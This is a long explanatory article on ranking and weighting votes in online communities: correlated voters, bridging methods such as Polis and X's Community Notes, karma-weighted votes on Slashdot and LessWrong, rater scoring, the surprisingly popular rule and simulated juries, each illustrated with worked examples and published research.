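|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to judge an item | Rank by the Wilson lower bound | Unseen items stay at the bottom |
| Position bias | Shuffle the order or reserve places for new items | Readers see more weak posts |
| Herding | Hide scores and shuffle the order until enough people have voted | Later voters can still copy |
| Majority bias | Count upvotes only up to a low ceiling | Items that both groups like get no extra credit |
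| Active members outvote the rest | Let newcomers vote sooner | New voters may not know the norms |
| Votes that mix quality with agreement | Separate votes or labels | People may press both buttons the same way |
| Downvotes used to punish people | Make downvotes private or remove them | Outsiders can't measure disapproval |

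## Counting agreement across groups that usually disagree

A low ceiling on upvotes gives no extra credit to a comment that both groups like. To reward such a comment, a site has to look at who voted for it as well as how many did. It can give less weight to votes from people who tend to vote alike, or it can use bridging, which ranks items by their approval among people who usually disagree.

### What 100 votes are worth

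Independent voters have different quirks, which tend to cancel out. One person dislikes puns, another is in a bad mood, and neither has much effect on the average of 100 votes. Quirks that voters share don't cancel out. If every pair of votes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones.

Even a small correlation between votes matters when many people vote. If half of all votes are upvotes, a correlation of 0.1 means that two people vote the same way 55% of the time instead of 50%. But 100 voters form 4,950 pairs, and the effect accumulates across them. The formula gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), so the 100 votes carry about as much information as 9 independent ones. The margin of error for an evenly split vote grows from 10 percentage points to 32.

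| Correlation between voters | 100 votes are worth | 1,000 votes are worth | 10,000 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

More voters soon stop helping, because the total can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent votes.

This matters when votes are used as evidence of something beyond the voters, such as whether a post fits a forum's norms or what members who didn't vote would think of it. If the question is only how many people upvoted, a count of 600 is accurate however similar the voters are.

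An analyst has to subtract each item's average before measuring the correlation between voters. Otherwise two careful people who both upvote good posts and downvote bad ones would seem to be copying each other. The remaining correlation may come from herding, but also from shared friends, newspapers or politics, so hiding scores won't remove all of it.

### Discounting people who vote alike

Some proposed voting systems discount votes from people who have something in common. *Plural Voting Model* describes one that lets people cast several votes for the same project. The system compares each person with groups of voters and takes the square root of the person's votes if they belong to the group or share any other group with one of its members. Sixteen votes from such a person count as 4, while 16 votes from someone with no connection still count as 16.

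This discount would change nothing on a site where each member has one vote per comment, because the square root of 1 is 1. Such a site could instead take the square root of each group's upvotes and add the results. In the 600/400 forum, the comment that only group A likes would then get 24.5 points, and the one that 55% of each group likes would get 33.

The square root is a crude discount because it treats two people who share only a chess club the same as two people who share every group. The formula for the effective number of votes is more precise, but it can give a faction of 40 people nearly as much influence as a group 15 times its size. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, 600 votes count as 9.9 independent ones, 400 count as 9.8, and 40 count as 8.2.

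A site also has to know which users belong to the same group. If it relies on users to report their groups, they can gain influence by hiding their membership. If it relies on voting records, it may penalise users who vote alike because they have all read the rules.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging takes the idea further by looking for agreement between opponents. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that systems that direct people's attention, such as social media feeds, often reward division because outrage attracts clicks and replies. They want these systems to reward content that increases understanding and trust between opposing groups.

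One sign of such content is what Ovadya and Thorburn call "diverse approval", when people approve of an item even though they would normally disagree with its author. Someone can approve of a comment as fair even if they think it is wrong. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish diverse approval from showing people more posts from the other side, which can make relations worse. They acknowledge that the evidence for diverse approval as a signal is limited.

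Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, ranks comments in this way. Participants write short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis places participants with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five groups. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, it then takes the number of people in each group who agreed with a comment, adds 1, and divides by the number who voted on it plus 2. Finally, it multiplies the groups' results together.

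In the 600/400 forum, the comment that only A likes would score 0.002, and the one that 55% of each group likes would score 0.30. Polis protects minorities by multiplying the groups' results, but this also gives them something close to a veto, because one small group that unites against a comment can keep it from scoring well even if everyone else supports it.

Multiplying approval rates can also favour a comment with uneven support across groups, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Structure of Bridging*. Suppose one group has 70 people and another has 30, and two comments each have 60 supporters. If 60% of each group approves of the first comment, Polis scores it 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If everyone in the small group but only 30 people in the large one approve of the second, Polis scores it 1 × 0.43, or 0.43. Polis therefore ranks the second comment higher, although most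 of the large group doesn't approve of it. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it ranks the first comment higher.

Both platforms also depend on a single division into groups, which may be the wrong one. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) recomputed the groupings for 119 Polis conversations and found more groups than Polis had reported in 33 of them and fewer in nine. The number of groups depended on settings such as the maximum the program was allowed to find. It rarely depended on the random starting point, since repeated runs gave identical results 97.8% of the time.

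Blair and colleagues propose measures that don't need fixed groups. To score a comment, they take each of the other comments in turn, split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and check how well the comment being scored does on both sides. The score is the average over all the splits. In their tests, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method.

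### How Community Notes works

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, run by X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar programmes.

When the programme started in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% helpful ratings. A large group of like-minded raters could therefore publish whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced this rule:

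predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

Leniency allows for raters who call almost everything helpful. The positions represent viewpoints on a line with zero in the middle. The product of a rater's position and a note's position is positive if they are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The program infers all the positions from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and places people close together if they judge the same notes alike.

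The program looks for the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy for the overall mean, leniency and helpfulness as for the positions. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible, and a note's helpfulness score reflects what is left. X publishes a note if its score is at least 0.40, labels it "not helpful" if the score is −0.08 or below, and labels it "needs more ratings" if the score is in between.

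The following example has three raters at position +1 and one at −1. It leaves out the penalties and sets the overall mean and each rater's leniency to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Ratings from the three at +1 | Rating from the one at −1 | Plain average | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second note | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

For the first note, helpfulness plus position equals 1 and helpfulness minus position equals 0, so helpfulness and position are both 0.50. The three raters at +1 give the second note an average of 0.67, so its helpfulness plus position equals 0.67. Its helpfulness minus position equals 1, so its helpfulness is 0.83 and its position is −0.17.

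The formula counters majority bias because helpfulness here is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, however many raters each side has. If there were 300 raters at +1 and they voted in the same proportions, the results would be the same.

Although both results exceed the 0.40 threshold, X would publish only the second note, because the real formula also subtracts the overall mean. That mean was 0.17 when Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on X's full data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Subtracting it would reduce the two results to 0.33 and 0.66, and X's penalties would lower them slightly further, to 0.32 and 0.63.

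The example also shows a weakness in the method, which gives each voter a lot of influence when few people on their side have voted. If the lone rater at −1 had rated the second note 0, the note's helpfulness would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.33.

### Whether bridging chooses better notes

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared the new bridging formula with the old 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, who saw misleading posts either with or without a note. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging formula were 41% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. People also found the bridging notes more helpful than those chosen by the old rule, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

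The 41% is probably too high. The survey used only 38 notes, and the researchers used its results to choose between several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm may have done well partly by chance. In a larger survey in April 2022, that algorithm chose a different set of notes, which reduced agreement by 26%. All the researchers worked for Twitter. Still, the results suggest that bridging can find notes that work for both parties, which matters more for this purpose than the size of the effect.

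*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after the switch on 28 February 2022. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.155).

The study's clearer findings concern the raters. It covered 4,367 contributors between July 2021 and September 2022. Before the switch, their estimated positions formed two distinct camps, which gradually became less distinct afterwards. A measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups, where 1 is a perfect split, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, so people disagreed more, but their disagreements followed the same divide less often.

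The new rule may have caused this. A banner told raters that the majority would no longer decide, so they had a reason to look for notes the other side could accept. The pattern was similar among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't explain all of it. But the switch came four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave people a new subject to disagree about. Bertani and colleagues didn't compare topics, and they acknowledge that other changes at the time could have affected the results.

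### Helpful notes that never appear

Nobody knows which of X's unpublished notes are helpful, so to estimate how many helpful notes X's algorithm fails to publish, Truong and colleagues ran it on simulated notes whose helpfulness they had set. They created 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with the ratings spread as unevenly as those on X. The algorithm failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they plotted, although the paper's discussion puts the error rates in the simplest case at 30–40%.

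In a smaller simulation with 2,000 notes, every rater rated every note, and the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. So the formula seems able to find helpful notes, at least when raters fit its assumptions. The main difficulty is probably estimating each rater's position and leniency from only a few ratings. The algorithm missed more than 80% of the helpful notes when raters differed greatly in leniency, and nearly 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful when the notes were very one-sided.

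These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how much notes vary in helpfulness and raters in leniency, which nobody can observe directly. The simulated raters also differed in viewpoint along only one dimension, as the algorithm assumes, so this was an easier test than real disagreements would be.

Few notes on X are rated helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% had the label "needs more ratings". That label is misleading because it covers notes that have hundreds of ratings but no agreement, with helpfulness between the two thresholds, as well as notes that do need more ratings.

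This is partly deliberate, because Twitter's researchers considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one and set the penalties accordingly. But delays make the notes that do appear less valuable. According to research cited by Truong and colleagues, X publishes notes an average of 26 hours after they are submitted, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

Small communities have fewer raters. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, found notes in 79 languages, but some language communities hardly used the programme. X has separate versions of its algorithm for countries that joined recently and for communities that don't speak English, to help their notes appear.

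A shortage of ratings can look like unfair treatment by the formula. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the median for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the paper put the Greek rate at 11.7%. The gap came mainly from a shortage of raters, so the remedy is more raters rather than a lower threshold.

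### True but divisive

A formula based on agreement tends to exclude claims that are true but divisive. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. The share of notes that X publishes also varies by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos put it at 27.2% for scams, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Notes on scams may be better, but political opponents can also agree more easily that a cryptocurrency giveaway is fake.

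This is a serious fault for fact-checking, because people need corrections most on subjects where many of them are wrong. A note with an accurate figure for immigration is still accurate if half the raters dislike it. Publishing every note that the majority likes wouldn't solve the problem, since the majority can be wrong too. Bridging can find corrections that both sides will accept, but a site needs another way to handle the rest.

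Agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee that an item is good. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority. A site that rewards diverse approval might also promote puppy videos, which nearly everyone likes but which do nothing for political discussion. They add that some divisions may not be worth bridging, for example when one side doesn't respect the other's human rights, and that conflict can bring about necessary social change.

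### More than one line of division

X's formula places everyone on one line, which Andreou and Sirivianos found too simple. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on each of two lines. The first line mostly corresponded to political left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it.

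Adding a second line never worsens the model's fit to past ratings, so the researchers tested it on ratings the model hadn't seen. It reduced the typical error by 6%, while a third line made almost no difference. They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine. Positions on the second line still helped predict how those raters would judge notes on the two subjects. The second line therefore seems to reflect something lasting about the raters, though not necessarily trust in institutions. The researchers didn't measure trust directly, and part of the second line may reflect region or language.

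This also makes the war a plausible explanation for what happened on X in 2022. Notes about Ukraine and Russia divided raters about as much along the second line as along the first. An influx of such notes could have made the two old camps look less distinct even if no rater had changed their behaviour.

Even when left and right rate a note similarly, X is less likely to publish it if it divides raters along the second line. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7% of the fifth that were most divisive.

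Adding a second line to the formula wouldn't be enough to publish these notes, because the two-line model also rated them low on helpfulness. It would only show that people at one end of the second line liked them. X could then require agreement across both lines, which would leave even fewer notes, or across either one, which would let through notes that many people reject.

A bridging formula can miss smaller groups altogether. Suppose that 5% of a forum's members are deaf and spread evenly across its political divide. If they object to a joke about deafness and everyone else approves of it, the joke has 95% approval on each side, and a formula based on that divide will rank it near the top. Polis could do better, but only if deaf members' votes differed enough from everyone else's for the program to put them in their own group. Ranking by total score would do no better than bridging, but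 the danger is that people will trust a bridging score more because it is supposed to protect minorities.

The most active raters may also influence which divisions the program finds. On X, the top 10% of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. If these raters disagree mainly about party politics, the program will have much more evidence about that division than about the ones that matter to everyone else.

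### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes one common kind of cheating harder, because a hundred fake upvotes from the same side count for little. But Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that a small coordinated group could still make the two sides falsely appear to agree on up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes. They have since added countermeasures to X's algorithm.

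Stopping a note may be easier than publishing one. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, dishonest raters could block nearly all the helpful notes they targeted once they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were. X ignores raters whose judgments too often differ from the outcome, but this filter stopped working when there were enough dishonest raters to influence the outcome.

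### Using bridging to measure a subreddit's norms

Some of these objections would carry less weight if a subreddit used bridging to learn about its norms instead of to check facts. An accurate note is still accurate when half the raters reject it, so hiding it is a mistake. But if half the members of a football forum think gloating about a rival team's defeat doesn't belong there, the forum has no shared norm in favour of gloating, and the score should reflect that.

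But a single bridging score isn't enough, because members can disagree in different ways. If moderators know each voter's group, they can report both the midpoint of the groups' approval rates, as in the worked example, and the gap between them.

| Approval in the two groups | Midpoint | Gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 87.5% | 5 points | Both groups welcome it |
| 95% and 10% | 52.5% | 85 points | The groups disagree |
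| 55% and 50% | 52.5% | 5 points | Members disagree, but not along group lines |
| 10% and 5% | 7.5% | 5 points | Both groups reject it |

The second and third items have the same midpoint, but the groups disagree only on the second. Moderators who saw only the midpoint might ban something that one group values highly, or mistake a difference in personal taste for a dispute between the groups.

When nobody knows the groups in advance, the program has to find them, and it may find a division unrelated to the one the moderators had in mind. In r/progun, which probably has few supporters of gun control, the main division might be between hunters and collectors. In a subreddit that often reaches r/all, it might be between regular members and visitors. Bridging would then give visitors about as much say as members, even though the study is meant to measure the members' norms. Trolls who upvote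 insults would cause the same problem if they formed the second group, since their votes would count heavily against a norm that everyone else accepts. Analysts should therefore remove outsiders' votes first and read some comments at each end of the line before deciding what it represents.

As in an audit, members would have to judge whether a comment belongs in the forum, without seeing its score. Otherwise bridging could give a very high score to a joke that both groups enjoyed but neither wants allowed, or count the groups as agreeing when both had only followed the same early votes.

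Reddit could run such a system on its existing votes, while a subreddit's moderators could run a small version as a survey. If 60 regular members each judged 20 of 40 comments, every comment would get 30 judgments. X at first required only five ratings per note and ten per rater. The moderators could ask members which team they support or how long they have belonged, then compare the groups without estimating anyone's position.

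The moderators would also have to choose their own threshold. A subreddit that used a test as strict as X's to decide which comments to allow would remove many that most members of both groups accept. It would also lose much of its debate. In the 600/400 forum, bridging gives a comment that only B likes the same score as one that only A likes, so B is no longer at a disadvantage, but both comments rank below inoffensive ones that everyone likes. People come to a forum like r/changemyview to read opinions they reject, so bridging would work well there for identifying the shared rules of debate but poorly for ordering the page.

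## Giving some voters more weight than others

Bridging depends on which side each voter takes. A site can also give better judges a higher rater weight, which is how much one person's vote counts in the total. Sites can't observe good judgment directly, so they rely on substitutes such as karma, agreement with the final result or skill at predicting other people's answers.

### Slashdot's rationed points

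Slashdot rationed its moderation points and gave them only to readers with high karma, so everyone else's opinion of a comment had a weight of zero. Other readers, called meta-moderators, marked individual moderation decisions as fair or unfair. Slashdot used their verdicts to drop bad moderators and give good ones more points.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of this system's records from 2003. Rationing spread the power widely. 24,069 people moderated, typically about seven times each, and nobody outside the paid staff moderated more than 164 times. The staff had unlimited points but made only 2.4% of the decisions. Nearly a third of the moderators posted no comments in those two months, so the scores included the judgments of people who otherwise stayed silent.

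Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they checked, including 94% of those that raised a score and 77% of those that lowered one. In the 600/400 forum, where people approve only of their own group's comments, two randomly chosen members would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Slashdot's moderators evidently had no such split, but they had earned their karma partly from earlier moderators, so people with unusual tastes were less likely to become moderators.

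Even when most meta-moderators thought a decision was unfair, other moderators often left it alone. They reversed 34% of the unfair score increases and 40% of the unfair reductions. They were least likely to reverse unfair decisions on low-scoring comments, because many moderators never saw those comments. An unfair decision on a comment at −1 had a 25% chance of reversal, compared with 57% at a score of 4.

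Karma also affected a comment's starting score. Comments by users with very high karma could start at 2, and those by users with very low karma could start at −1. Moderators acted on 30% of the comments that started at 2 but only 9% of those that started at −1. Comments that started higher still tended to finish higher after Lampe and Resnick controlled for the author's karma and the comment's length, although they could not measure quality directly.

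They suggested showing moderators every new comment, whatever its score, until enough of them had seen it. If none of them changed the score, the site would treat it as correct. This would also have sped up scoring. More than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than three hours to get there, by which time half the discussion was usually over.

Stack Exchange also uses reputation to decide who can vote, but it counts every qualified member's vote equally. A threshold like this can exclude newcomers, but one veteran still can't outvote several other qualified members.

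### When karma buys bigger votes

LessWrong gives members with more karma bigger votes. Readers click once for a normal vote, or click and hold for a strong one. These are some of the weights listed by jimrandomh and others in the site's explanation of the system:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
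| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A score of 9 could therefore come from nine newcomers or from one member with 10,000 karma. Anyone who uses such scores to study norms also needs to know how many people voted.

Because members earn karma from other members' votes, these weights can increase an existing majority's advantage. In the 600/400 forum, each comment from A scores +200 and each from B scores −200. After everyone has posted five comments, each member of A has 1,000 karma and each member of B has −1,000. Suppose the forum now adopts LessWrong's weights, and members below zero keep a one-point vote.

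| Type of vote | Points from A | Points from B | Score of a comment only A likes | A's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 600 | 400 | +200 | 60% |
| Normal | 1,200 | 400 | +800 | 75% |
| Strong | 3,600 | 400 | +3,200 | 90% |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the membership is the same as before. If people with B's tastes joined and B's members still had one-point votes, B would need more than 1,200 members to beat A's 600 in a normal vote, and more than 3,600 with strong votes.

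Downvotes cause most of this damage. If members could only upvote, five comments would earn each member of A 3,000 karma and each member of B 2,000. Their strong votes would be worth 7 and 6 points respectively, so A's share would rise only from 60% to 64%. LessWrong's karma thresholds are far enough apart that a moderate difference in popularity has little effect on voting weight.

Karma also depends partly on luck. An author who gets a few lucky early votes gains karma, which then gives their votes on other people's comments more weight. Luck tends to average out for people who post often, but majority bias doesn't.

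The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, adopted LessWrong's system. In *Poll*, a discussion there in April 2025, Toby Tremlett argued that the system helps make moderation sustainable and that karma is an imperfect but useful sign of good taste. Tremlett usually agreed when votes pushed a post below zero. Another member, quoted in *Vote power should scale with karma*, supported the principle but thought 8 points was too much for a strong vote, because a couple of them could bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread.

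*Revisiting the karma system* objects that the people with the most karma tend to be the most active and are probably already the most committed to effective altruism. A commenter on *Please don't vote brigade* saw little wrong with that, since a forum for a particular community may reasonably give its committed members more say. This is a fair defence of using the system to choose what people read, but it does little to support using the scores to measure what all members accept, because less committed members' votes count for less.

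### Grading voters by the result

Community Notes also grades the people who rate its notes. Since September 2022, each contributor has had a Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their five latest notes end up labelled "not helpful".

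This gives people a reason to hide their disagreement. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the choice a rater faces as

rating = *ρ* × own opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected result.

The weight *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely raters stick to their own opinion. The model assumes that it is lower for controversial notes. Suppose a rater considers a note helpful (1) but expects X to reject it (0). If *ρ* is 0.9, the model gives a rating of 0.9, close to the rater's real opinion. If *ρ* is 0.4, it gives 0.4, which is closest to "somewhat helpful". The researchers prove that under this model the estimated helpfulness of some notes can stay wrong however many people rate them, because each rater partly reports the result they expect.

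They looked for this behaviour by running X's algorithm week by week on public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. New members could have caused that change, so the researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active in both periods. The correlation between these people's ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

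The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The share of posts that got a helpful note rose from 6.2% to 19.9% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial ones. Both shares rose partly because the threshold for "helpful" became easier to reach at around the same time.

All of this fits people protecting their scores, but it doesn't prove that they were. Twitter began showing notes to all its US users that October, and midterm elections followed in November. Bertani and colleagues found that the two camps had already become less distinct after the switch to bridging in February, months before Rating Impact existed. The bridging formula also determines the result that raters have to match, so some who moved towards the middle may have been looking for notes both sides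 could accept.

The researchers' proposed repair rewards consistency instead of agreement, and it has two stages:

1. Fit the usual formula to all the ratings. This gives a predicted rating for each rater and note, which the program subtracts from the actual rating to find the error.
2. Average each rater's squared errors, give the rater a weight of 1 divided by that average, and fit the formula again using these weights.

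A rater whose ratings are typically 0.2 away from the prediction gets a weight of 1/0.04, or 25. One whose ratings are typically 0.5 away gets 1/0.25, or 4. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight if their disagreement is predictable.

When tested on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. So it predicted typical ratings much better but probably reduced the largest errors very little. The test doesn't show that X would publish better notes by using it.

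Predictability is also an odd measure of good judgment. A partisan who approves of every note from one side and a rater who calls everything helpful are both easy to predict. A careful rater may be harder to predict, especially if their ratings depend on something the formula leaves out, such as trust in institutions. The mathematical argument for the weights depends on people rating honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the new rule would make them more honest.

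Slashdot's meta-moderation created a similar incentive to conform. Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, had more than half of their checked decisions marked unfair. The rest may have agreed with the community, or some may have spent their moderation points on safe choices so they would keep receiving points.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

People who have knowledge that others lack often realise they are in the minority. Two related methods use this by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer.

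Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. It scores an answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 15%, the answer scores log 2. If the average prediction was 60%, it scores minus log 2. People also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer.

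*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which items they recognised from a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. Participants paid according to their score claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to choose an answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects whichever answer gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted, even if most people voted for another.

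Suppose a forum's moderators lifted a ban on links to personal blogs last month, but only 35 of 100 members noticed. When asked whether the ban still exists, those 35 say no and the other 65 say yes. The 35 know that the change got little attention, so they expect only 30% of members to say no. The 65 expect 10%. The average prediction is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 10%, or 17%. Since 35% say no, more than the predicted 17%, that answer is surprisingly popular, and the rule picks it.

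The method works in theory because a correct answer should be more popular when it is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes although it isn't. People who know these percentages but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say yes. The actual 60% is lower than their predictions, so the method selects "no".

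Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

A majority vote can lose information that individual voters have, as happened with the art prices. Expensive works are rare, so a person who is unsure will sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of correctly choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

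The advantage is smaller for predictions about the future. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked people to forecast sports and US election results. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Forecasts | People | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
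| 216 football games | Best on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 elections | Best on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among people who had shown they knew the subject, but worse among those who only said they did. Even its best result was a difference of only three or four elections. An earlier football study reported that the rule got 174 of 256 results right, but Lee, Danileiko and Vi found a coding error and lowered the figure to 170 in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, leaving the rule slightly behind the majority. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), the rule also did worse than a majority vote at combining answers from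 language models. These results fit earlier research, cited in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which concluded that a simple majority is surprisingly hard to beat consistently.

### Why a surprise doesn't settle a norm

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the rule could work for almost any topic, including moral questions, because nobody has to know the right answer later. But the argument for the rule still depends on there being a right answer that affects how people vote. When a forum polls its members on whether jokes belong there, the purpose is to learn the members' own views.

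Suppose 60% of members want jokes and 40% don't, but members predict on average that 75% want them. The rule then selects "no jokes", against the wishes of most members, because members underestimated the opposition. That could easily happen if the opponents have stopped posting, so the gap between predicted and actual opposition is useful for detecting self-silencing, but it doesn't change how many people hold each opinion.

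Voters can also cheat by giving false predictions. Suppose everyone in the 600/400 forum knows the size of both groups. If B's members falsely predict 0% support for their own answer, the average prediction falls from 40% to 24% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 0%). B's answer then wins with the same 400 votes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule was designed for voters who don't behave strategically, an assumption that is doubtful in a dispute over norms.

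The truth serum suits opinions better, since it rewards honest answers without declaring one of them correct. But *Collective Revelation* explains that the serum's guarantee for matters of taste assumes that people's preferences behave like independent random events whose probabilities everyone knows. That assumption may fail in a forum with two factions, whose members may have very different ideas of what other people think.

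### Juries, real and simulated

A site can also choose a few members at random and have them read a comment before voting on it. Random selection gives quiet members the same chance of judging as active ones, which corrects for unequal turnout if most of those chosen agree to serve. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that juries of members can make platforms' decisions on disputed content seem more legitimate.

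Random juries only partly protect a minority. In the 600/400 forum, a jury of 12 would have a majority from A about two thirds of the time and a majority from B about 16% of the time, and would otherwise be evenly split. B would therefore win some decisions, but only by chance. With 101 jurors, B would have a majority only about 2% of the time.

Jurors can also talk before they vote. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that combining the conclusions of small discussion groups gave better answers to general knowledge questions than combining individual answers. Discussion might also reveal why a comment offends people. But a confident juror could sway the others, so their votes would no longer be independent.

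Asking a real jury about every comment would take too long, so Gordon and colleagues built a model that simulates one. They trained it to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using people's past toxicity ratings, from 0 to 4, and information about each rater. A moderator fills the jury's 12 seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The program draws 100 juries that match the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict, with 1 or more counting as toxic.

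The jury's composition can decide the outcome. Suppose the model predicts that members of A would rate a comment 0.4 and members of B would rate it 2. With eight seats for A and four for B, the average is 0.93, so the comment is classed as acceptable. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to 1.07, so the comment is classed as toxic, even though seven of the 12 jurors consider it almost harmless. The system can search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, which shows moderators how much the decision depends on whom they chose.

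On comments not used in training, the model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only people's groups had an error of 0.81, so learning how individuals differed from others in their group accounted for much of the improvement.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. The proportion of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better or that a real community would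 accept them.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested a newer model whose predictions matched or beat those of jury learning on every dataset. The model took about half as long to train, and its predictions were most clearly better where raters disagreed most.

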